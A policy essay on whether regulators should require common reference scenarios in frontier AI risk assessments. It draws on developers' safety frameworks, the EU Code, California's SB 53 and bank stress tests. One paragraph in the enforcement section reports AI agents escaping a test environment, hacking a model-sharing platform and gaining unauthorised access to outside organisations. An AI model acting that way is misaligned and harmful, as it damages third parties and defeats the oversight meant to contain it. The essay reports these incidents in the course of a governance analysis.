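# Should regulators mandate common reference scenarios for frontier AI risk assessments?

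## What a common reference scenario is and what a mandate would change

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies build them. Before releasing one, the company normally assesses whether someone could use it to do severe harm, such as carrying out a biological attack or disabling a power grid, and whether it could escape human control. Each assessment is based on a scenario that describes who does what, to whom, and with how much help from the AI. The companies mostly write these scenarios themselves. A regulator could instead require them all to use the same ones, much as banking supervisors test large banks against the same hypothetical recession. Whether regulators should do so depends on how it would affect the comparability of results, the temptation to tailor work to a known test, and the chance that everyone makes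 the same mistake.

The question arises because developers are expected to assess risk without an agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that EU rules, a Californian statute and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but leave the method largely undefined. Developers have filled the gap with safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The risks, threat models and thresholds in these frameworks vary, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

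Developers have quite different attackers in mind when they assess risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker from twelve developers' frameworks. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1m of computing. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" without further detail. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. Zhang worries that two companies can report on what looks like the same risk while assuming different attackers, and that an outsider cannot always tell. The survey covers only published policies, so some companies may define their attackers more precisely in private, where outsiders cannot see the definitions.

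### From scenario to decision

A scenario describes a situation without claiming it will happen, unlike a forecast, which predicts what will happen, usually with a probability. "Suppose a criminal gang has unrestricted use of this model" is a scenario, while "there is a one in ten chance that a gang will have it by June" is a forecast. A reference scenario is a situation, with some inputs fixed, that several assessors analyse. An own scenario is one that the assessed company writes for itself.

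A threat scenario describes how an AI system could lead to a harm, including the actor, the steps and the target. One developer's example, which appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the end-to-end compromise of a fully patched computer network with state-of-the-art protection. A capability scenario is an assumption about what AI systems can do at a given time and who can use them. A risk model is the reasoning or calculation that turns a scenario's inputs into an estimate of likelihood and severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist on having both the scenario and the estimate, because people need the causal story to understand the risk fully and the numbers to settle trade-offs.

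Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a good example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. In the threat scenario for one of them, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing program, steals and locks the company's data, and demands money. The paper pairs this threat scenario with two capability scenarios. In one, the attackers have unrestricted use of an AI as good as the best of October 2025. In the other, their AI can reliably do every task in two hacking benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

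The model's inputs are the number of groups that attempt such attacks, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage from a success. The team first estimated these for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using incident records and security firms' statistics. Nine security experts then estimated how each number would change if the attackers had an AI able to solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert made fifty estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, and gave a range for each. A program repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and combined them into a spread of possible yearly damage.

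The study stopped at the estimate and advises against using its exact figures for decisions. In a working regime, someone would compare the estimated yearly damage with a limit. Aviation has such a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, then judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a release.

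### What a regulator can prescribe

The phrase "common scenario" can mean at least five different things, and they differ a lot in how much they leave to the developer.

| The regulator fixes | In the ransomware case | The developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The list of risks | "Assess AI-assisted cybercrime" | Which attacks, by whom, on whom |
| The narrative | A criminal group extorts a small company through a flaw in its public software | All the numbers |
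| The numerical inputs | How many groups attack, how often, and the damage per success | How to estimate what its own model adds |
| The method | Which steps to model, whose estimates to use, how to combine them | The evidence about its own model |
| The pass mark | The yearly damage above which a developer may not release | Whether to add safeguards or hold the model back |

A list of risks is the least demanding of these and would achieve the least. Zhang cites a parallel in environmental, social and governance ratings of companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six rating agencies and found that correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence, and a common list would have removed only that part. A list also cannot be complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating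 risks nobody has yet seen, starts from the premise that the relevant events in frontier AI cannot all be enumerated. Even in cybercrime, where past incidents are plentiful, Murray, Barrett and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack, and the companion study modelled nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude that totals from a partial set may be better read as a minimum than as the size of the risk.

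A shared narrative makes risk estimates more comparable, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the ransomware study, human experts and language models playing the part of experts made estimates for the same scenario, using the same risk model. The increase in total risk was much larger with the human experts' estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average, but the language models often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70 per cent. The human experts also disagreed among themselves far more about quantities than about probabilities.

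If experts generally disagree more about quantities than about probabilities, the quantities are the inputs most worth fixing in a reference scenario. That is awkward for a regulator, who would be setting official values for what the experts know least about. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from nine people and one scenario. As the paper notes, a probability cannot exceed one but a quantity has no upper limit, so some of the extra spread may come from arithmetic alone.

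Prescribing the method raises a different difficulty, because there are several established ways to model how harm unfolds and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which suits which AI risk. They accept that two groups who model the same scenario differently will struggle to compare their answers. They still favour keeping several models in use, because agreement between models built on different assumptions is a reason for confidence, and disagreement points to the assumption that matters most. A single compulsory method would make answers easier to compare but would remove that check. Their argument is no objection to a shared scenario that different groups model in different ways.

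### How firmly a regulator can prescribe it

The regulator also has to decide how binding the reference scenario should be. It can be optional, in which case the developers with flattering results have the most reason to use it. It can be a default that developers must use unless they give good reasons for another, in which case the regulator needs staff who can tell whether those reasons are good or merely convenient. It can be compulsory alongside developers' own scenarios, so that every developer reports one common result and adds whatever fits its own product. Or it can be compulsory and exclusive, so that results from other scenarios don't count.

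A regulator can prescribe some parts of a risk assessment more firmly than others. It could make the list of risks compulsory, offer the attack numbers as a default and let developers choose the method. Touzet and colleagues sketch a different mix. Developers would have to model their risks themselves, independent experts would audit the work, and the regulator would compare the results with a compulsory limit set in advance.

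### Two invented developers

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. Developers A and B each estimate how much damage their new model would add through cyberattacks on large companies. Both use the same formula:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × added chance of success × harm per success

The added chance is how much having the model raises the attackers' probability of success in an attempt. A puts it at 2 percentage points and B at 1. Both assume $50m of harm per success, but A assumes 100 attempts a year and B assumes 1,000.

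| Attempts per year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own figure (A: 100, B: 1,000) | $100m | $500m |
| 300, fixed by the regulator | $300m | $150m |
| 3,000, if that is the true number | $3,000m | $1,500m |

On A's and B's own figures, B's model looks five times as dangerous as A's, although it gives an attacker half as much help. Their different guesses about the number of attempts outweigh the difference between the models. Results are comparable when they differ because of the things assessed and not because of the assumptions, so these results are not comparable. Once the regulator fixes attempts at 300 for both, the ranking reverses and reflects how much each model helps an attacker.

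If the limit is $200m and each developer uses its own figures, A may release and B may not. Using the common figure reverses that result. A common limit therefore rewards the developer with the lowest guess when developers choose their own inputs, unless an auditor catches the low guess.

The regulator can rank the two results without the right number of attempts, because attempts multiply both equally. A's result is twice B's whether the figure is 300 or 3,000. But the number matters for the size of the risk, and therefore for the pass mark. If the scenario prescribes 300 and the true figure is 3,000, both results are ten times too low, and B has passed a $200m limit with a model that adds $1.5bn of harm a year. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake in a prescribed input or method that affects every assessment using it.

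Even with one input fixed, the others can also differ. "Added chance" depends on the baseline, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises most developers' frameworks for measuring a new model against existing AI systems rather than against people working without AI. If A measured its 2 points against attackers with no AI, and B measured its 1 point against attackers who already had last year's model, the new ranking is no more reliable than the old one.

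The number of attempts is harder to standardize because it depends partly on the model. A capable AI can draw in less skilled attackers and let each of them attack more often. Murray, Barrett and colleagues have their experts estimate both effects. If B's model is cheap and easy to get, 1,000 may have been the right figure for B, and the regulator's 300 would then have removed a real difference and made the assessments less comparable. The regulator could instead fix the number of attempts in a world without AI and let each developer estimate the increase. That would restore the real difference but also bring back some of the guesswork.

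Gaming means improving the result on a prescribed scenario without reducing the risk it stands for. Suppose the regulator's scenario has attackers start with deceptive emails to a company's accounts department, and Developer A trains its model to refuse help with those emails. The model's measured addition to the attackers' chance of success falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5, and A's reported harm falls from $300m to $75m. The model still adds 2 points for attackers who use another route. Before the mandate, A could influence its reported harm by choosing its own assumptions, such as 100 attempts, because there was no standard to hold it to. The mandate removes that option but lets A lower the reported figure by training its model for the prescribed scenario.

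Herding happens when assessors converge on the same assumptions and methods, so that their errors coincide. Before the mandate, anyone who read both reports could see that they differed tenfold on the number of attempts and could infer that nobody really knew it. After the mandate, both reports use 300, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Averaging the results can also partly cancel separate mistakes, but not a mistake in a shared input.

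Developers' estimates can converge even without a regulator. The ransomware team approached 43 security experts and nine agreed to take part, and companies that all consult such a small pool will tend to hear the same guesses. Separate guesses can also all be wrong, as A's and B's were both too low from the start. If the regulator required its scenario alongside the developers' own, it would still see 100 and 1,000 next to its official 300 and could ask each developer for its reasons, but it could not have learned from either figure that the answer was 3,000.

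## How frontier AI developers choose their risk scenarios now

Real developers have nearly as much freedom over their assumptions as the invented developers A and B. The EU and three American states now expect the largest developers to have a safety framework, and the EU's rules also list a few risks that developers must consider. But developers still mostly choose what to assume about who the attacker is and how often attacks happen, what to compare their model with, and how much harm is too much.

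### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly dangers specific to such models that could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but it is vague about how to assess the risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 provides the detail, chiefly in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

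Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies have an incentive to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, because regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support when the Code came out, but Meta said it would not sign.

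A signatory begins by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights. The compulsory risks are described broadly. For example, the entry on cyberattacks mentions critical infrastructure as a possible target but does not specify an attacker, frequency or amount of damage.

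Next, the signatory writes its scenarios. The rule for this step, Measure 2.2, is one sentence long. It requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, with an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which leaves the signatory to choose the attacker, the target and the steps.

That choice also affects how the company must test its model. The Commission's chapter requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the "misuse actors" in the company's scenario could. A company whose scenario involves a lone amateur therefore faces a lower testing standard than one whose scenario involves a professional gang. The chapter also requires state-of-the-art testing whatever the scenario, which should narrow the difference.

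The signatory then models how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", but this requirement doesn't specify a particular method. Companies can also comply with estimates in different formats. The chapter's examples include the single word "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high", and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

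The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests are weak or attackers get round its safeguards, and it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria. CSET sees some value in this, because a company that has set its tiers in advance cannot simply adjust its tolerance when a release is due. However, the company can still set lenient tiers at the start. Developer A could adopt a limit of $200m a year and Developer B a limit of $600m, and both could release on their own figures.

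The chapter also lets companies skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier "safe reference model". To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the company need not bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. If all the identified risks meet the conditions, it can also stop updating its report to the regulator every six months.

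This gives each company a fixed point of comparison, but not one shared across companies. To use a rival's model, a signatory would need all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system), so in practice it will nearly always use one of its own. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without a full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison can show that a company's new model is about as safe as its old one, but not whether either is as safe as another company's.

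The Commission's chapter is much more specific about who might steal a model. Unless a more capable model is already free to download, every signatory must plan to protect its model against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1m on the attempt. The group has its own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. A company that departs from the chapter's list of protective measures must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and explain in its report how it does so.

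The drafters specified a common attacker for model theft but left the attacker unspecified for misuse. This may be because they could draw on published computer security guidance for theft, including a report on protecting models by the research organisation RAND, which the chapter mentions.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could move towards common scenarios without changing the Code. When signatories compile their list of risks, they must consider relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes. If the Office published a reference scenario, they would have to consider it but could choose not to use it.

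The Office also sees far more than the public does. Each company must give the Office a report that includes its assumptions about how people will use the model, its risk modelling results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. The Office can therefore compare the companies' assumptions, but outsiders mostly cannot.

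### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

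The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

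Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, listed the subjects of the requests as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These were examples, so the requests may cover more, but she did not mention the choice of scenarios. Checking that choice would be a lot of work for a few dozen people, because they would have to learn each company's assumed attackers, baselines and methods before judging whether its scenarios were appropriate. A common scenario would give them at least one set of assumptions that applied to every company.

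### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. According to the passages of the statute in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer defines those thresholds. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

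The state can fine a developer up to $1m for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises little in its framework runs little risk of being fined. A framework that names a precise attacker and a measurable threshold is easier to violate than one that refers to "severe" harm. One advantage of publication over the EU's arrangement is that anyone can read the frameworks and compare them.

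New York's and Illinois's laws, like California's, are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California may go further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor announced recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies.

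### One risk in four frameworks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected extracts from twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The extracts show how differently companies can describe the same danger. The table compares four thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Attacker | Help measured against | What the attacker can then do |
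|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated in the threshold | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
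| Microsoft, "High" | A PhD-level expert, or a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science education | Not stated in the threshold | Develop and deliver a novel threat (the expert) or a known one (the medium-skilled person) |

A science graduate counts as having a "basic" background under Anthropic's framework but as "medium-skilled" under Microsoft's. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by resources instead of education, so it is hard to say where a graduate with little money or a rich group without scientists would fit.

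The names of the levels are also inconsistent. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to carry out a known attack. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, and reserves "Critical" for more extreme cases, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily conclude that a Microsoft model rated "Critical" was more dangerous than an OpenAI model rated "High".

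The thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen, which the graduate could not have done with 2021 tools, but does not help release it. On a literal reading, the model crosses OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the attacker create the threat. It does not cross Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also include deployment or delivery. Whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on an estimate of expected harm. The four companies could therefore reach different answers about the same model, even if all of them report honestly.

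Baselines can make just as much difference. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. The two are probably close in practice, since few people had useful AI help with biology in 2021. Meta's highest threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. On one reading, the baseline includes every other AI system. A dangerous model would then no longer "uniquely enable" a scenario once a competitor had released a similar model, and each release would make the next easier to justify.

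Google DeepMind's threshold includes the phrase "reference scenarios" but does not define them, and no rule requires other developers to use the same ones. Meta, which is not in the table, goes further and lists five scenarios for chemical and biological weapons, such as a well-resourced group of skilled people scaling up production of a high-impact agent. The list shows that a company can publish scenarios this detailed on a sensitive subject, although the extracts give no numbers for how many such groups exist or how much harm they could do.

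### What comparisons of the frameworks have found

The twelve frameworks have many elements in common. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, eleven describe measures against theft, and nine set capability thresholds. But METR, which compiled these counts, included an element however loosely the company had defined it, and it points out that some policies differ substantially. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others do not.

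The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Eleven of the twelve list biological weapons or a category that includes them, but only two, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, list harmful manipulation under that or a similar name. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU Code requires its signatories to assess, so some signatories may assess it in documents that only the AI Office sees.

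The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, a risk-management organisation. SaferAI scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores has supporting quotations and reasons so that others can check it. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

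The team also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 75 per cent for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), but only 47 per cent for identifying risks and 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating them.

Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, and the study suggests they can also borrow from other industries. There is less good practice to copy for scenarios and risk analysis. Even the best parts of existing frameworks combined would fall well short of the study's standard, so a regulator would have to write much of the material for reference scenarios itself or pay others to.

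The weaknesses were often in the parts that make results comparable. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and the authors worry that this could weaken standards across the industry.

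The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how they behave or how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's 34 per cent and Cohere's 8 per cent do not mean that Anthropic's models are four times safer. The team acknowledges that scoring involved judgement, and its criteria come from a proposal whose lead author also worked on the study. Someone who thought aviation and nuclear power were poor models for AI would choose other criteria and might get a different ranking. The finding about vague thresholds depends less on the team's judgement and criteria, because anyone can check it against what the companies wrote.

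### The case for leaving the choice to developers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, starts from the premise that developers know their systems best. It favours letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way out of a dilemma in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

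The argument from expertise is stronger for some inputs than for others. A developer knows better than anyone what its model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It has less of an advantage in estimating how many criminal groups exist or what a week without computers would cost a hospital. In the formula that A and B used, the developer is best placed to estimate the added chance of success, but mostly not the number of attempts or the harm per success. A developer that monitors its users does have some evidence about the number of attempts, though, because it will see attempts at misuse that government statisticians can't.

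The pace of AI development is another reason to leave developers some discretion. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Recent events partly support this. Singer and colleagues report that dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed became documented concerns within a year. A scenario written into the statute in 2025 could have missed them. But a regulator can issue scenarios separately from the law and revise them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Signatories already have to reassess their own frameworks at least every twelve months, so common scenarios updated on the Code's timetable would probably lag behind the companies' own.

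Developers also point out that the science is unsettled. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as a way to stay flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is a fair reason to let companies try different methods, but it does not explain why a threshold should leave out its baseline, since a company can state an assumption clearly and change it later. Unsettled science also makes it more useful to combine results. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy, and companies' evidence is hard to combine if they assume different attackers and baselines.

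The main objection to letting developers choose their own risk scenarios is that they have a conflict of interest. ARI, an advocacy group, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also objects that AI has "no common measuring stick". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives some support to the worry about conflicts of interest. It found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Companies did not always record what they had changed and why, so it was hard to tell whether these changes were sensible corrections or retreats. The EU Code now requires signatories to keep such a record.

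Verification is supposed to address the conflict of interest, but it is not yet strong enough to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard elsewhere, such as extensive use of non-public information by independent auditors. If a developer assumes an unskilled attacker, for example, an outsider cannot properly judge that assumption without seeing the developer's test results and what it knew about its users.

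Singer and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. Regulators could take a smaller step than prescribing a scenario by requiring developers to state the attacker, the baseline and the point at which the attack counts as successful for every threshold. Readers could then see that OpenAI's "High" and Microsoft's "High" are different things. They still could not tell how a model that OpenAI had assessed would have scored under Microsoft's definition, because nobody would have tested it against the attacker in that definition.

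## Capital stress tests of US banks and mortgage firms

Since 2002, US regulators have twice used common scenarios to decide how much capital large financial firms must hold. The first attempt covered the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and ended with a government rescue. The second began in 2009 and still covers the largest banks, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has now agreed to disclose models it long kept secret.

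### How a capital stress test works

Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners. Losses come out of it first, and a firm that runs out of capital can no longer repay everyone it owes. A capital stress test estimates how much capital a firm would have left after a bad recession.

According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a capital stress test has two essential parts, scenarios and models. The scenario sets out the future path of variables such as unemployment, growth, interest rates and house prices. The models use those paths to estimate losses on each firm's mortgages, company loans and other assets.

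A hypothetical bank has $100bn of assets and $12bn of capital. The regulator prescribes a recession scenario, and the models project that the bank would lose $9bn on its loans and earn $3bn from its other business. Its capital falls to $6bn, or 6 per cent of assets. If the minimum is 5 per cent, the bank passes. A second bank with the same loans but $10bn of capital ends at 4 per cent and fails. It must then raise money, shrink, or stop paying its shareholders until it has enough capital.

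Besides the shared narrative, the regulator usually fixes the numerical inputs, the method and the pass mark. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, which Microsoft published to draw lessons for AI, Judge writes that the regulator typically supplies the scenario, the bank supplies data about itself, and the regulator runs its own model on the data. Unlike Developer A, the bank cannot pick a convenient assumption, so it can game the test only through its choice of which assets to hold.

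### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and either keep them or guarantee them for investors. In mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. Congress had created a regulator for them in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to do this. When the test came into force in 2002, people called it state of the art, and three prominent economists concluded in a paper for Fannie Mae that a firm meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

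Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met the stress test's capital requirement in all 24 quarters that it applied, usually by a wide margin. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5bn from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed part of the test to find out what had gone wrong. They looked at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the two firms' business.

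The test required each firm to hold enough capital to stay above zero through ten years of stress, plus another 30 per cent of that amount for management and operational failures. The scenario had two versions, one with sharply rising interest rates and one with sharply falling rates. For mortgage losses, the law required OFHEO to find the worst regional experience on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and it used house prices in the surrounding region from 1984 to 1993.

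Each quarter, a statistical model estimated how many borrowers on the firms' current mortgages would default and how many would repay early. The model used inputs such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. The test then used these estimates to project each firm's income and losses over ten years and to calculate how much capital it needed.

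OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Lending changed in the meantime. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90 per cent of the house price was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. The model also lacked variables that had since become common, such as credit scores. At the end of 2007 it predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the loans would default within two years, but about 2 per cent did. Frame and colleagues fed the model the house prices that actually occurred, so the house-price scenario did not cause these errors.

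The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough, compared with almost 18 per cent in the crisis, and they rose by 2 per cent over ten quarters before they fell. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the test put little stress on new loans when they were most at risk.

Frame and colleagues then calculated when different versions of the test would have required more capital against these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45 per cent.

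| | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model as published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Model updated every quarter, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The published test's warning therefore came in the same quarter as the takeover. Either correction alone would have brought the warning forward by roughly nine months, and both together by about two years. The right-hand column relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew the prices of 2008, and the credit rating agencies missed the fall too. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for choosing a scenario milder than the crisis, because a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved. But updating the model required only data that were already available.

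Even the corrected test shows both firms as safe until 2006, although lending standards did not change greatly around that time. This is because the test assumed the firms would do no new business, so it covered only the loans they already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The government's auditors reviewed the assumption of no new business in 2002 and advised OFHEO to keep it, because any guess about future loans would be speculative.

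#### What the firms could do with a published test

The 1992 law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to run it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the two firms had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements.

Because Fannie Mae had the full model, it could calculate how much capital a batch of loans would require before buying it, and see which risks did not raise the requirement. Borrowers' credit scores had no effect on the result, for example, so loans to people with poor scores required no extra capital. Frame and colleagues argue that publication turned the test into a compliance exercise, gave the firms less reason to build good risk systems of their own, and would have let them take risks that the model measured poorly.

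They don't show that the firms did this, and some of their results suggest otherwise. If the firms had bought large numbers of loans that were dangerous in ways the model ignored, adding credit scores and loan paperwork to the model should have improved its forecasts a great deal, but it made no significant difference. Adding unemployment and local house prices, which the firms did not control, helped most. So the failure looks more like a shared error than like gaming. Both firms' results depended on the same outdated model and mild scenario, and the rules included no second estimate that contradicted them.

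Publication may still have contributed by making the error hard to correct, because any material change to the model had to go through a formal public procedure again. But OFHEO was also politically weak, and might have left a secret model unchanged too. It depended on Congress for its budget every year, while the two firms spent $172.4m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget came with a condition that its director be replaced before it could spend the money.

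### Why the Federal Reserve published scenarios and hid models

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) ran its first common test in February 2009, during the financial crisis. The test covered the 19 largest US banking companies. Many economists credit it with calming investors, who could now see how the banks compared. The government had also promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately, which must have helped people believe the results. The Fed then made the test annual.

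The models are the same for every bank, so two banks with identical portfolios get identical projected loan losses, even if one is much better at choosing borrowers or collecting debts. This makes the results comparable, but it can also hide real differences, as the fixed number of attacks may have done for Developer B. Banks regularly complain that the models do not fit them, and some are probably right.

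For most of the test's history, the Fed published the scenarios but kept the models largely secret. Banks couldn't improve their results by selling assets after seeing a scenario, because it came out early in the year and the results depended on the portfolios they had held at the end of the previous year. Preparing for the last scenario also gained them little, since the next year's would be different. Publication let outsiders judge how severe the recession was and let banks run their own projections on it.

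The Fed's models change much less from year to year than its scenarios do. A bank that knew the equations could use them with every purchase to look for assets whose risks they understated. The Center for American Progress (2018), a think tank, argued that the Fed needs its own models because banks have an interest in models that keep their capital requirements low. It also argued that the Fed should vary the shocks, because banks could easily predict the test if the same ones were repeated every year.

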